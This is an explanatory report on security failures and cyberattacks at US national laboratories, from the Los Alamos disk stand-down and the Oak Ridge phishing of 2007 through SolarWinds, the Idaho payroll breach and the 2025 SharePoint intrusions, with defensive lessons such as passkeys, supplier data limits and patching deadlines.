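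NNSA agreed to reimburse almost all the costs of the stand-down itself, which GAO thought reasonable because the contract allowed the laboratory to stop work over serious safety and security concerns. But in April 2005 NNSA said it intended to disallow $14.3 million, which the university would then have to pay. That was $8 million in pay for the first two days and $6.3 million in small subcontractors' claims and other extra expenses. The university objected that employees had been at work on those days, and the dispute was still unresolved that November. Even if NNSA had won, the university would have lost about $20 million, a sixth of the laboratory's own cost estimate, and taxpayers would have paid the rest.

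In March 2006 NNSA told Los Alamos and six other contractor-run sites to use separate cost codes in any future stand-down. GAO counts its recommendations on tracking costs as implemented.

### The theft that an inventory could not catch

The stand-down greatly improved the way Los Alamos stored its disks. By March 2005 the lab kept about 20,000 pieces of accountable media in 20 central libraries and 14 smaller branches. About 40 trained custodians ran the libraries and branches and reported to the security division. Scientists had to check out any disk they needed. Custodians took inventory daily at first, but in February 2005 NNSA allowed them to switch to weekly.

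One of these libraries was in a secure room where, from September 2005, a subcontractor's employee scanned classified documents for a searchable archive. On 17 October 2006, during a drug investigation, police searched the employee's home and found a flash drive with images of classified documents and several hundred pages marked as classified. DOE's inspector general, Gregory Friedman, investigated how the material had left the laboratory and reported in *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory* that it came from the scanning project.

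The laboratory had not disabled or secured any of the USB ports that could be used to copy data from the room's classified computers. The computers stood in lockable racks. The laboratory had bought such racks after an earlier security incident, but at some point decided not to lock those in secure rooms because the computers in them did not count as CREM. Friedman's sources thought that locked racks could have prevented the copying. A personal flash drive would not have been in the CREM database, so the custodians in the library could have accounted for every disk and still missed the theft.

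The paper probably came from a fast printer on the classified network. The employee had no need to print, but the laboratory gave every user access. Colleagues said the room was so noisy that they would not have heard the printer running.

The network's security officer was responsible for about 150 users across 22 square miles and had too little time for the job. The officer rarely visited the room, did not know about the scanning project, and left most of the work to deputies. The deputies had too much authority because they were also system administrators and could approve their own changes to the computers. Friedman's team asked how common this was across the laboratory, and the incomplete responses suggested that 62 percent of such staff could be supervising their own work.

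The danger was well known. After a scientist copied secrets onto disks in 1999, the Energy Secretary ordered the laboratories to make it physically impossible to move classified data onto unclassified devices, but neither DOE nor NNSA wrote the requirement into its computer security policy. In the spring of 2006, Los Alamos engineers warned each other in e-mails, also sent to NNSA's local office, that someone could easily plug a recording device into an open port. That office had the equivalent of one and a half people to review the laboratory's systems, and they did not visit the systems. DOE's independent inspectors normally came every two years but had not completed an inspection of the classified systems for about four years, partly because of the 2004 stand-down.

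The laboratory told Friedman that it had since secured almost all the vulnerable ports and ordered staff to hand in their flash drives, but his team did not have time to verify this. According to GAO, by March 2008 the laboratory had also removed the functions that let classified computers create or copy accountable media. Unlike an inventory, this can stop someone from making an unregistered disk. The number of accountable pieces had fallen to about 4,300, a large reduction but still more than twice the 2,000 that Nanos had hoped to get below by September 2006.

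In July 2007 the Energy Secretary ordered the laboratory's new managing contractor, Los Alamos National Security, to correct the failings by December 2008 or face fines of up to $100,000 per violation per day. GAO doubted that the improvements would last, since the order included no means of sustaining them after that date. The contractor's financial incentives were also weak. It lost 65 percent of one performance payment because of the theft, but it still earned almost 90 percent of the $2.7 million set aside for security performance that year.

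### Was the stand-down out of proportion?

Nanos argued that he had no choice. The two incidents followed a run of others, including two electrical accidents that nearly killed workers, and he was no longer sure whether the laboratory was safe or secure. The reviews before the restart found 430 problems that had to be fixed first, which seemed to support him. An unnamed official quoted in AFP's *US admits 'missing' disks behind Los Alamos purge never existed* (2005) said DOE had no regrets, because the search had uncovered people who were not doing their jobs.

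Many employees disagreed. Some started a blog that accused Nanos of destroying the laboratory and led to a petition for his removal in February 2005. Others thought the laboratory had brought this on itself. In the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *A Review of Ongoing Management Concerns at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), Congressman Bart Stupak read out one employee's comment that "Nanos is not the problem. He is our punishment." Stupak doubted that much had changed, because three workers had been exposed to plutonium in March 2005 after a series of basic safety failures.

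Stopping work with CREM was reasonable when two disks of weapons data seemed to be missing. The security case for stopping everything else is much weaker. Almost nine-tenths of the laboratory's activities were low-risk, and halting unclassified office work did little to protect classified disks. Other DOE sites stopped only their CREM work and still introduced custodians and checkouts. Before July 2004, NNSA's local manager had discussed with the laboratory a series of smaller stand-downs focused on safety at individual facilities. The wider halt may have been justified on safety grounds, but even after it, the laboratory left open the ports that made the 2006 theft possible.

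Domenici compared the missing disks to a "false positive" in a medical test. A doctor would normally order a second test before a drastic treatment, but Los Alamos had no quick way to check whether the disks had ever existed. NNSA's administrator, Linton Brooks, testified that it took several months to work out what had happened. If the custodian had entered each bar code only after seeing it on a finished disk, the two numbers would not have been in the database.

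## Resisting deceptive e-mail, from Oak Ridge in 2007 to later campaigns

Stealing data from a classified network usually takes an insider or a portable drive, but a laboratory's unclassified networks accept e-mail from anyone. An intruder can therefore try thousands of employees from a distance and needs only one to open a malicious message. In the autumn of 2007 someone tried this on several national laboratories, and Oak Ridge gave the fullest account of the attack.

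### The 2007 intrusions

On 29 October 2007, employees at Oak Ridge began to receive e-mails that looked like official correspondence. At least six more waves followed, according to CBS News' *Phishing At Top Lab Lands A Big One*. One version announced a scientific conference, and another claimed to concern a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission. The messages asked the reader to open an attachment or follow a link. Doing either planted a program on the employee's computer that let the intruder copy and retrieve information, according to *Potential Identity Theft*, the laboratory's notice to past visitors. The laboratory did not name the program, but Vaas (2007), in *Phishing Attack Hits National Labs*, suggested it was a keylogger or something similar. A keylogger records what someone types, including passwords.

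Thom Mason, then the laboratory's director, wrote to staff that the thieves had made about 1,100 attempts using seven different e-mails, and that about 11 people had opened the attachments. Press accounts agree on 11, but they all got the figure from the laboratory, which was still investigating. They differ on the 1,100. *China Link Suspected in Lab Hacking* (Markoff, 2007) gives it as the number of employees who received a message, which would be about a quarter of the staff, while CBS News gives it as the number of messages. If it was the number of messages and each recipient got all seven versions, only about 157 people received them, and about 7 percent of them opened an attachment.

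The intruders then reached a database containing the names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers of people who had visited the laboratory between 1990 and 2004. Oak Ridge believed that the intruders had stolen data from it, and the laboratory sent about 12,000 letters to people who might be affected. Munger (2007) reports in *Cyber hackers hit ORNL; thousands potentially affected* that these people included scientists, university officials, business people and journalists, but not children on school tours. The laboratory warned that some of its addresses were out of date, so the number of victims may have been higher.

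A laboratory spokesman told CBS News that the intruders had "no access at all" to Jaguar, Oak Ridge's supercomputer, which was then the second-fastest in the world. That same week, Mason told staff that reconstructing the attack would take weeks or longer, so the spokesman ruled out access before the investigators had finished.

Intruders got into Los Alamos about a week after the first Oak Ridge e-mail. They removed "a significant amount of data" from the Yellow network, the laboratory's main unclassified network, a representative told Nextgov's *National labs suffer cybersecurity breaches* (2007). Another report, Waterman (2007), in *U.S. labs under cyberattack*, has a spokesman putting the number of compromised computers in single figures. The laboratory told its staff on 9 November. (Munger gives 4 November, but that was a Sunday.)

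A keylogger could have collected the simple passwords that GAO criticised on the Yellow network, although it is unclear whether that happened. Pacific Northwest also found that intruders might have compromised one desktop computer, but it could not yet tell whether the attack was related.

### Who sent the e-mails

FBI and Homeland Security officials told ABC News they believed the attacks came from China, but investigators could not tell whether the government or a private group was responsible (*Hackers Launch Cyberattack on Federal Labs*, 2007). Little public evidence supported a Chinese origin. Markoff obtained a confidential Homeland Security memo listing internet addresses used in the attacks, some of which researchers traced to China. But China had one of the world's highest proportions of infected personal computers, and an intruder anywhere could have routed traffic through them.

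The attacks on the laboratories may not all have come from one group. Mason thought the Oak Ridge e-mails were part of a coordinated campaign. A Homeland Security official told Waterman that the attacks of that period resembled each other but were not necessarily linked. Los Alamos would not comment on a connection with Oak Ridge. Homeland Security called the attacks sophisticated, but researchers told Markoff that amateurs often used the same technique.

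### Why steal a list of visitors?

Mark Rasch, a former head of computer crime at the Justice Department, told Waterman that the intruders might simply have taken whatever they could get. But he also thought a foreign intelligence service could use the list to find people with access to classified information.

The list would help attackers choose whom to approach, because it identifies about 12,000 people with a connection to Oak Ridge. It would also help them write the next round of deceptive e-mail. A physicist who visited in 1998 is more likely to trust a message that mentions the visit, and she may now work at another laboratory or for a weapons contractor. Her Social Security number and date of birth help to distinguish her from others with the same name and to match her to records stolen elsewhere. These details hardly ever change, so a list that ended in 2004 was still valuable in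 2007.

Mason said there was no evidence that anyone had used the data, but he wrote this only about five weeks after the first e-mail. A spy would also have less reason than a thief to do anything the victims would notice. The laboratory could have reduced the harm by deleting old Social Security numbers, unless federal rules required it to keep them.

### The chance that nobody opens the message

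After the breach, Mason told his staff that "every security system at ORNL was in place and in compliance" and reminded them not to open attachments unless they were absolutely sure who had sent them.

If each of 1,100 messages has the same probability *p* of fooling its reader, independently of the others, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^1,100. About 1 percent of the messages worked at Oak Ridge, which would make that chance 0.99^1,100, or about 1 in 63,000.

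| Share of messages opened | Expected number opened | Chance that nobody opens one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent (Oak Ridge) | 11 | 1 in 63,000 |
| 0.5 percent | 5.5 | 1 in 250 |
| 0.1 percent | 1.1 | 33 percent |
| 1 in 1,600 | 0.7 | 50 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 0.1 | 90 percent |

Even if training halved the opening rate, the intruder would still be almost certain to get in. Staff would have to cut the rate to one message in 1,600 to have an even chance of stopping the campaign, and they would have to do as well against the next one. Bruce Brody, a former head of cybersecurity at DOE, told Waterman that protecting all users from such attacks was "almost impossible".

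A filter that removes messages before anyone sees them can help more. If it removed 90 percent of the 1,100, there would be a 33 percent chance that nobody opened any of the remaining 110, the same as if staff had been one-tenth as likely to open each message. Livermore's filters apparently did even better. The laboratory received about 1,000 e-mails with attachments that October and November, and its spokesman told ABC News that its systems had stopped the attack. But he called the messages "spam-type", so they may have been cruder than the ones Oak Ridge received.

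The 90 percent figure does not reflect that filters tend to catch either every copy of a message or none. If a filter had stopped six of the seven Oak Ridge versions but missed one that went to 157 people, the chance of nobody opening it would have been only 21 percent.

Readers' decisions are not really independent either. Colleagues warn each other, and a clumsy message may fail with everyone. Suppose that half of all campaigns fool nobody and the other half fool 2 percent of readers. The average is still 1 percent, but the intruder now fails half the time, which is much better for the laboratory than 1 in 63,000, although the intruder can try again. By contrast, if some employees are more careless than others and the average stays at 1 percent, the chance that nobody opens a message is slightly lower than in the table.

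Training is more useful for getting people to report suspicious messages, because then the large number of recipients helps the laboratory. If 157 people receive the first wave and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 3,000. Once someone reports it, security staff can delete the remaining copies and look for infected computers before the next wave. This won't undo the first infection, and a fast intruder may already have reached other computers.

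*The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025), from the DOE Office of Inspector General, reports that six DOE sites that auditors reviewed required staff to take training on spotting and reporting suspicious activity. Five of those sites had also sent staff fake phishing messages as an exercise. The auditors did not publish the share of people who fell for the messages, which would have been a better measure of the training than the fact that it took place.

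Oak Ridge's reminder in 2007 did not end the problem there, since intruders got in by e-mail again in April 2011.

### Cold River

The Oak Ridge e-mails installed a program. An intruder can instead ask for the password on a web page that imitates the real login page, which leaves nothing on the victim's computer for antivirus software to find.

Cold River, a Russian hacking group, used this method against Brookhaven, Argonne and Livermore in August and September 2022. In an article republished by Carrier Management (2023), Reuters cited internet records showing that the group had built a fake login page for each laboratory and e-mailed nuclear scientists to get their passwords. Five security experts attributed the attempts to Cold River based on technical traces from its earlier campaigns. Reuters could not establish whether any attempt had worked. DOE told Newsday in January 2023 that it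 had found no evidence of compromised information and that its review was ongoing.

Eleven months later, the Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2023) described a successful attack. It alleges that on 30 May 2022 the group set up an e-mail account in the name of a State Department employee and used it to write to a nuclear engineer at a DOE facility. Days later the engineer clicked on a link and entered a work e-mail password. The group logged in and added a mailbox rule that sent anything from the IT department to the deleted items, so the engineer would not see a warning about the strange logins.

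In August the group created six more false accounts to write to the engineer's colleagues, including one that imitated the engineer's personal e-mail address. Mason's 2007 rule would have given little protection, because a colleague might well have felt sure who the sender was.

From July to September the group also e-mailed staff at several DOE facilities, posing as employees of other facilities. Some of these e-mails mentioned an attachment but didn't include one. In late September one recipient wrote back to ask for it, and the group replied with a PDF containing a link to a page for stealing passwords. This trick leads victims to request the dangerous file themselves, so they are expecting it when it arrives. The prosecutors do not allege that this employee entered a password.

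The indictment and DOE's statement can both be accurate. Prosecutors did not name the engineer's facility, and it may not be one of the three laboratories in the Reuters article. The engineer also gave up the password before August. Prosecutors counted 17 such facilities, the same as the number of national laboratories, so the engineer probably worked at a national laboratory. DOE may also not have discovered the break-in by the time it made its statement.

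Prosecutors also officially identified the group as part of Center 18 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. They charged an FSB officer and Andrey Korinets, an IT worker whom Reuters had already linked to the group. Korinets told Reuters he knew nothing about Cold River. Both men were in Russia, and no court had tested the charges. The Justice Department later seized 41 of the group's web addresses, and Microsoft seized 66 more, according to CBS News. DOE staff were again among the group's targets.

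### Logins that a fake page cannot steal

A password works for anyone who has it. Adding a one-time code stops a thief who saves the password for later, but a fake page can log the thief in by passing both to the real site within seconds, before the code expires.

Passkeys close this gap. They use a standard called FIDO, and work roughly as follows:

1. The user's phone, computer or security key creates a pair of linked keys for one website. The website stores the public key, and the device keeps the private one secret.
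2. When the user logs in, the website sends a random number. The browser passes it to the device with the address of the page that is asking.
3. The device signs the number only if it has a key for that exact address.
4. The website checks the signature with the public key.

Korinets allegedly registered an address that spelled "Microsoft" with an "l" in place of the final "t". A tired reader could easily miss the misspelling, but the device would have no key for that address, so it would sign nothing.

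A login of this kind should have kept Cold River out of the engineer's mailbox if the account had allowed no weaker way to log in. It would have done much less against the program at Oak Ridge, which could have used an employee's connections once they were open.

Large organisations can adopt the method. About 40,000 people at the Department of Agriculture use FIDO, according to *Phishing-Resistant Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA) Success Story* by CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency. At DOE, an audit by the Office of Inspector General (2017) found that only one of the sites reviewed required a second factor of any kind for software applications.

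By fiscal year 2024, most of the six sites in the DOE Office of Inspector General's review were using phishing-resistant logins effectively. The auditors rated this use from 1 to 5, with 4 counting as effective. Four sites reached 4 for ordinary users, and five did for administrators. One site scored 3 for ordinary users and only 2 for administrators, whose accounts an intruder would want most. The auditors did not name the sites, so some may not be laboratories, and they warned that the results might not represent the whole department. The next year's review, DOE Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy’s Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026), made 33 findings, some about access to financial systems, but the public version has no ratings for individual sites.

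Berkeley Lab, a DOE science laboratory in California, has published more about its progress. It opened a passkey trial to volunteers in December 2025 and began enrolling its operations staff in April 2026 and its researchers in May, according to Berkeley Lab (2026). Staff still type a password, but the passkey replaces the six-digit code. During the changeover, they can cancel the passkey request and enter a code instead. A fake page could still collect that code, so the laboratory will get the full benefit only when it removes that option. Berkeley Lab's *New Passkey Dashboard and Temporary OTP Access Coming Soon* describes a narrower exception for older software. Employees must log in with a passkey before they can use codes for ten minutes, so a thief with only the password could not get in this way.

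Supercomputer logins are further behind in resisting deceptive e-mail. NERSC, the supercomputing centre at Berkeley Lab, requires a password and a code that changes every 30 seconds, according to NERSC's *Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA)*. At Oak Ridge's computing facility, most users enter a PIN and a code from a token, but holders of "Open" accounts need only a password, according to OLCF's *Authenticating*. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also uses tokens. It has announced that it has begun to accept NNSA credentials based on cryptographic keys for some websites, but those sites are on its classified network, where users could not reach a fake page on the internet.

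One reason for the delay is probably that passkeys were designed for web browsers, while scientists usually reach a supercomputer through a text connection, often from a university that manages its own computers. But an intruder can still use a fake page to collect a scientist's supercomputer password and code, then enter them at once. At Oak Ridge or NERSC, the intruder could then log in to the research system without first breaking into the laboratory's business network.

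## Limiting breaches that come through suppliers and shared software

A laboratory that trains its staff, filters its e-mail and adopts passkeys can still lose data through another organisation. It installs updates from software companies and pays outside firms to store its personnel records. It also runs the same server programs as thousands of other organisations, so a newly discovered flaw in one of them exposes the laboratory too. Intruders used all three routes against DOE and its contractors between 2020 and 2025.

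### The SolarWinds update

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose software monitors the computers and other devices on a network. Intruders got into the company's systems and put malicious code into an update, which SolarWinds then signed and sent to customers in 2020. Customers' computers accepted the update as genuine because the signature was real. Installing updates promptly normally protects a laboratory, but installing this one let the intruders in. Monitoring software also gives intruders a good starting point, since it communicates with machines all over the network and often stores administrators' passwords.

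Sobczak (2020) reported in *Major hack hits energy companies, U.S. agencies* that at least two national laboratories used SolarWinds software. Two days later, Bertrand (2020) wrote in Politico that DOE and NNSA had evidence of hackers in their networks and were notifying Congress. Officials had found suspicious activity at Sandia and Los Alamos, the NNSA office that transports nuclear materials, DOE's field office in Richland, Washington, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate gas and electricity transmission. The German broadcaster DW reported that officials thought the commission had suffered the most damage.

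The next day, the Department of Energy (DOE) said in *DOE Update on Cyber Incident Related to Solar Winds Compromise* (2020) that its investigation had so far found the malware "isolated to business networks only". An unnamed source had told Turton, Riley and Jacobs (2020) that the hack affected unclassified systems. DOE's claim is more specific, because many research systems are also unclassified. But DOE made it within days of the first press reports, while the investigation was still under way. The claim also covers only the malware, and an intruder who had used the malware to collect passwords could have logged in to other systems without installing anything there.

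According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the US government later concluded that the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, directed the hackers. What they took from Sandia or Los Alamos, if anything, is not public.

DOE responded by disconnecting all the software it had identified as vulnerable. To do this quickly, a department has to know which programs it runs and where. GAO reviewed 23 agencies, including DOE, and reported in December 2020 that most lacked basic practices for managing the risks from technology suppliers. In an audit conducted between September 2022 and March 2025, auditors found that DOE still had no accurate inventory of its critical software and warned that the department might be unable to respond rapidly to another compromise (DOE Office of Inspector General, *Improvements Needed to Address the Department of Energy’s Exposure to Information Technology*, 2026).

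### Records held by suppliers and contractors

On 20 November 2023, Idaho National Laboratory learned that someone had stolen its staff records from Oracle HCM, a cloud service it used for payroll and benefits. The thief had got into the service's test environment, a separate system for trying out changes before they go live, according to the laboratory's *Data Breach Information*. Oracle's service had federal approval, and a subcontractor supported it. The laboratory said that the thief had not breached its own network.

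The test environment held real names, Social Security numbers, salaries and bank details. It included everyone who worked at the laboratory on 1 June 2023 and nobody who started later. This suggests that someone copied the live records at about that date and left the copy in place for almost six months. But SiegedSec, the hacking group that claimed responsibility, showed data from as late as 31 October, according to SC Media's *Data breach at Idaho National Laboratory claimed by SiegedSec*. The group may therefore have also taken data from after the laboratory's 1 June cut-off date.

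The theft affected 45,047 people, according to The Record's *More than 45,000 affected by cyberattack on Idaho nuclear research lab*, although the laboratory had only about 5,700 employees. About seven in eight of the victims were therefore former staff or relatives, and some of the people in the stolen records were dead. Some victims had worked for the Idaho Cleanup Project in 2005 and 2006, when it shared the laboratory's personnel system. Their records were later loaded into Oracle's service as those of former employees and were still there some 17 years after the sharing ended.

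It is not clear how SiegedSec got in. SecurityScorecard, a security company, suggested that the group had reused a stolen password. The company had found an account for the laboratory's recruitment site among logins that malware had collected from infected computers. SiegedSec had previously used exposed passwords to take Atlassian's data from one of the software company's suppliers. But the account might belong to a job applicant and would not necessarily give access to the personnel system.

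In February 2024 the laboratory reported that several employees had received threatening letters at home that contained their personal information and demanded money. The laboratory had offered victims at least one year of credit monitoring. A class action accused Battelle Energy Alliance, the managing contractor, of failing to protect the data, even though a supplier stored the records. The laboratory agreed to settle, and a court gave preliminary approval on 31 October 2025, according to *Idaho National Laboratory Settlement Ends December 2023 Data Breach Lawsuit*, a notice on ClassAction.org.

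Five months before the Idaho theft, two other DOE organisations lost data through MOVEit, a program for sending large or confidential files. Cl0p, an extortion group with links to Russia, used a zero-day in MOVEit to steal from organisations around the world. The two DOE victims were Oak Ridge Associated Universities, a contractor, and the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a nuclear waste site in New Mexico. *U.S. Energy Dept gets two ransom notices* (Gardner and Satter, 2023) reports that DOE received a ransom request for each. According to CyberMaterial's summary of press reports, the thefts may have exposed personal information about tens of thousands of people, including DOE employees, but did not affect the department's internal systems.

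The names caused some confusion. Oak Ridge Associated Universities is separate from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and a spokesperson told Ponca City News that the stolen material was unrelated to the laboratory. Federal News Network first reported that a cleanup contractor for the laboratory had been breached, then corrected the story because the victim was the waste site. Judging a laboratory's record requires checking who ran the server and whose data was on it.

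A file-transfer server needs to keep a file only until the recipient has collected it. Deleting files promptly would have left Cl0p less to steal, though it would not have kept the group out.

### The SharePoint attacks of July 2025

SharePoint is a Microsoft program for sharing documents and running internal websites. The 2025 flaws affected only copies that organisations run on their own servers, not the version in Microsoft's cloud. The dates in the table come from Microsoft (2025), CISA's *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025) and DOE's statements.

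| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July | First known attempts to exploit the flaws, as Microsoft later established |
| 8 July | Microsoft publishes security updates for SharePoint |
| 18 July | Attacks begin to affect DOE |
| 19 July | Microsoft warns customers about the attacks; new updates follow |
| 20 July | CISA lists a related flaw as one that attackers are exploiting |
| 22 July | Microsoft names three groups; CISA adds the two original flaws to its list |

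The attackers sent a specially written request to a SharePoint server exposed to the internet. Two flaws together let them skip the login and run their own commands. They then uploaded a small script that copied the server's machine keys, secret values that the server uses to recognise data as its own. An intruder with these keys could return even after the owner had fixed the flaws.

Installing the update was therefore not enough, so CISA told organisations to change the keys, install the update, change the keys again and restart the web server. The first change presumably shuts out an intruder who already has the old keys, and the second protects against one who stole the new keys before the update was installed. CISA also told staff to search the server by hand for malicious modules, because any they missed would load again at the restart.

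At some organisations, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2603 extracted passwords from a server's memory, moved to other computers, and changed network-wide Windows settings to spread ransomware.

DOE's account of its own breach is much milder. Its spokesman said the attacks had affected "a very small number of systems", which the department was restoring, according to *US Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack*, beSpacific's copy of a Bloomberg article. He credited DOE's security systems and its wide use of Microsoft's cloud with limiting the impact. The statement doesn't include the number of systems affected or their functions. DOE's press secretary, Ben Dietderich, confirmed that NNSA was among the victims, according to Cyber Daily.

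The press reports mostly add to this account. Bloomberg's unnamed source said that the attackers had compromised NNSA and other parts of the department, but knew of no loss of sensitive or classified information. Dietderich likewise told ProPublica that no such loss was known "at this time". ExchangeMonitor's *Wrap Up* (2025) reported that the attacks did not affect DOE's cleanup office, the Office of Environmental Management.

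Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, was also a target. DOE told Bloomberg Law that attackers "did attempt" to get into Fermilab's SharePoint servers and that staff quickly identified the attackers. DOE also said the servers were "back online", so they must have been offline for a time. The laboratory may have disconnected them as a precaution, or the attackers may have got further than "attempt" suggests.

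Later reports named another victim, the Kansas City National Security Campus, an NNSA plant that makes about 80 percent of the non-nuclear parts for US nuclear weapons. Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws* dates the breach to August, while ExecutiveBiz's *Foreign Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws to Breach US Nuclear Weapons Plant* dates it to 18 July. If the July date is right, this may be the NNSA breach that DOE had already confirmed. An August breach would mean the plant had probably left a fix uninstalled for at least ten days.

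The culprit is also uncertain. Microsoft attributed the wider campaign to two Chinese state groups, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, and to Storm-2603, which it judged with moderate confidence to be based in China. It was still investigating others who were using the same flaws. The campaign hit hundreds of organisations, so Microsoft's findings do not establish which group broke into NNSA. Press coverage often treated them as if they did. *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (Salem, 2025) is one example. Reports on the Kansas City plant suggested that either Chinese state hackers or Russian criminals were responsible. Investigators would need evidence from NNSA's own servers to identify the culprit.

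### What a laboratory can require and check

Moving software to the cloud makes the supplier responsible for installing fixes, but it also puts the laboratory's data on computers that its own security staff can't inspect. DOE credited the cloud with protecting it in 2025, although less than two years earlier, staff records had been stolen from a cloud service used by Idaho National Laboratory. Many laboratories will have little choice about moving SharePoint to the cloud, because Microsoft said it would end support for on-premises versions from July 2026, according to ProPublica, and CISA advises disconnecting unsupported servers from the internet.

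A laboratory can limit how much data thieves could steal from a supplier by letting the supplier hold less of it. The contract can list the types of record the supplier may keep and set a date for deleting each. A payroll service needs current employees' bank details, but it has little use for those of someone who left ten years ago. If the laboratory has to keep old records, it can store them on a separate system. Once a year, the laboratory could ask the supplier for a count of records by type and compare it with the number of current staff. At Idaho, a count of 45,000 people for a workforce of 5,700 would have given the laboratory reason to ask why the supplier held so many records.

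**Test systems.** Developers like to test with real records because invented ones may not include the unusual cases that break a payroll program. But more people often have access to a test system than to the live one, and fewer people watch it for intruders. A laboratory can require the supplier to replace names, Social Security numbers and bank details with false ones before copying anything. It can check by asking for a login to the test system and searching for a few of its own employees. Idaho's supplier had federal approval, so that approval can't replace this check.

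DOE's inspector general found that the department's sites did not always assess technology before buying it, even from companies under foreign ownership, control or influence. The auditors suggested that three of the sites they reviewed develop and carry out proper procedures for these assessments. Written procedures may not be enough, however, because 13 of the 33 weaknesses the inspector general reported for fiscal year 2025 were repeats from earlier years.

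**Patching deadlines.** In June 2026, CISA announced a directive requiring federal agencies to fix the riskiest flaws first (CISA, 2026). According to the security company Tenable, agencies have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws and must also check whether anyone has already used them to break in. The deadline depends partly on whether the machine faces the internet and whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw. *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (Federal News Network, 2026), published on a Tuesday in October, reported that agencies had until that Thursday to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The June directive is addressed to agencies, so DOE may need to write the deadlines into its contracts with the laboratories' operators. Laboratories can put the same deadlines in their supplier contracts and ask for dated scan results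 as proof.

A three-day deadline might not have protected DOE in July 2025. The attacks reached the department a day before Microsoft's public warning, so a deadline starting with the warning would have been too late. The updates of 8 July might have stopped attacks that used only the original two flaws, but Microsoft also found that the updates could be bypassed, and DOE called the flaw it faced a zero-day. Nobody had publicly reported attacks by 8 July, so the updates would probably not have had the shortest deadline anyway. The compulsory check for intruders would have been more useful, because it can find someone who got in before the fix.

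If staff use their laboratory password on a supplier's website, a thief who steals it there can use it to get into the laboratory. The supplier can avoid holding the password by accepting logins through the laboratory's own login system, which also lets the laboratory shut off an account at once. However, an intruder who took over the login system could then reach the supplier's service too. Sharing such a system with another organisation adds a further risk, as Pacific Northwest found in 2011. A supplier's technicians should have their own named accounts, which the laboratory turns on only while they are working.

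Software from suppliers needs limited accounts too. A monitoring program can often work with permission to read a device's status but not change its settings. The server it runs on also rarely needs to contact the internet, so limiting its outbound connections to approved destinations is practical. Such a limit would have hindered the SolarWinds intruders even though the tampered update carried a valid signature. A laboratory should also use different monitoring accounts for its business network and its research systems. Otherwise, a single tampered update could give an intruder administrators' passwords for both.

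## Tracing an intruder: Sandia and the Titan Rain investigation

When an intruder gets past a laboratory's defences, security staff have to work out what the intruder took, where the data went and who else is a victim. The evidence is often on computers that belong to somebody else. In 2004 Shawn Carpenter, a network security analyst at Sandia, searched such computers for a group of intruders whom federal investigators code-named Titan Rain. Sandia fired him, and he sued. Much of what outsiders know about the intrusions comes from him.

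### The break-ins

Carpenter first came across the group in September 2003, when he helped investigate a break-in at Lockheed Martin, the defence company whose subsidiary managed Sandia. TIME, which published his story in August 2005, says a very similar attack hit Sandia "several months later". Computerwoche's *Reverse hacker describes ordeal*, an interview with Carpenter, dates the Sandia breach to May 2004. That date may refer to his main discovery, because he found a large store of stolen files late that month. FCW's *Sandia backhacker wins $4.3 million judgment against Sandia Labs* (2007) cites court records showing that he began detecting attacks on Sandia in 2002, but other intruders may have carried those out.

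Carpenter told TIME that the intruders worked faster than any he had seen. They took over a hidden part of a computer's hard drive, compressed as many files as they could, and sent them to computers in South Korea, Hong Kong or Taiwan, and from there to mainland China. They then erased their traces and left a beacon, a program that let them back in whenever they liked. Each attack took 10 to 30 minutes.

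The group found some of its targets by scanning for vulnerable computers. Thornburgh's *Inside the Chinese Hack Attack* describes one night in November 2004 when a program scanned US military networks. It found the same flaw at sites in Arizona, Virginia and California, and reached a fourth site in Alabama less than six and a half hours after the first. A former government analyst was virtually certain that the intruders returned within a day or two to steal files, although the scan alone does not prove that.

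On a server in South Korea, Carpenter found hundreds of pages about the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, a NASA spacecraft, including designs for its propulsion, solar panels and fuel tanks. The pages were labelled as export-controlled and the property of Lockheed Martin. He also copied files stolen from Redstone Arsenal, an Army base in Alabama, including flight-planning software used by the Army and Air Force, and specifications for a system that plans helicopter missions. Other stolen documents concerned troop movements and body armour, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Sandia Hacker Gets $4 Million* (2007).

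The public record does not show that the Titan Rain intruders reached Sandia's supercomputers. It contains much more about files stolen from other organisations than about which Sandia computers the intruders entered. Carpenter told Computerwoche that in earlier investigations he had recovered stolen Sandia password files. Such a file might have helped an intruder log in to research systems, but there is no public evidence that the Titan Rain group had one.

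### The trail to Guangdong

Carpenter followed the intruders from one hijacked computer to the next until he reached three routers, which pass traffic between a local network and the internet, in Guangdong, a province in southern China. He concluded that the intruders' own computers were directly behind these routers. He installed a program on the main router that e-mailed an anonymous account whenever the group made a connection, and within two weeks he had almost 23,000 messages. He estimated that each router served six to ten workstations, staffed around the clock.

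Officials confirmed much less. For *Hackers' Chinese Staging Ground*, Graham (2005) interviewed four officials, who all insisted on anonymity. The table compares Carpenter's account with their statements and those other officials made to TIME.

| Question | Carpenter | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| Which networks did the group enter? | Lockheed Martin, Sandia, Redstone Arsenal and others | Hundreds of unclassified networks, including some at DOE |
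| What did it take? | Spacecraft designs, flight-planning software, other military files | Unclassified information, with few details |
| Where did the attacks come from? | Behind three routers in Guangdong | Chinese networks, which may have been relays |
| Who was responsible? | The Chinese government | Not established |

The officials told Graham that the intruders had not compromised any classified systems. Dawn's *Hackers probe Pentagon websites* (2005) reports that a Pentagon spokesman, Bryan Whitman, said on the record that there were no reports of anyone penetrating the military's classified networks. Computerwoche, however, lists classified documents among the files Carpenter said the group had stolen. TIME supports the officials, reporting that the known files were sensitive and often export-controlled but not classified.

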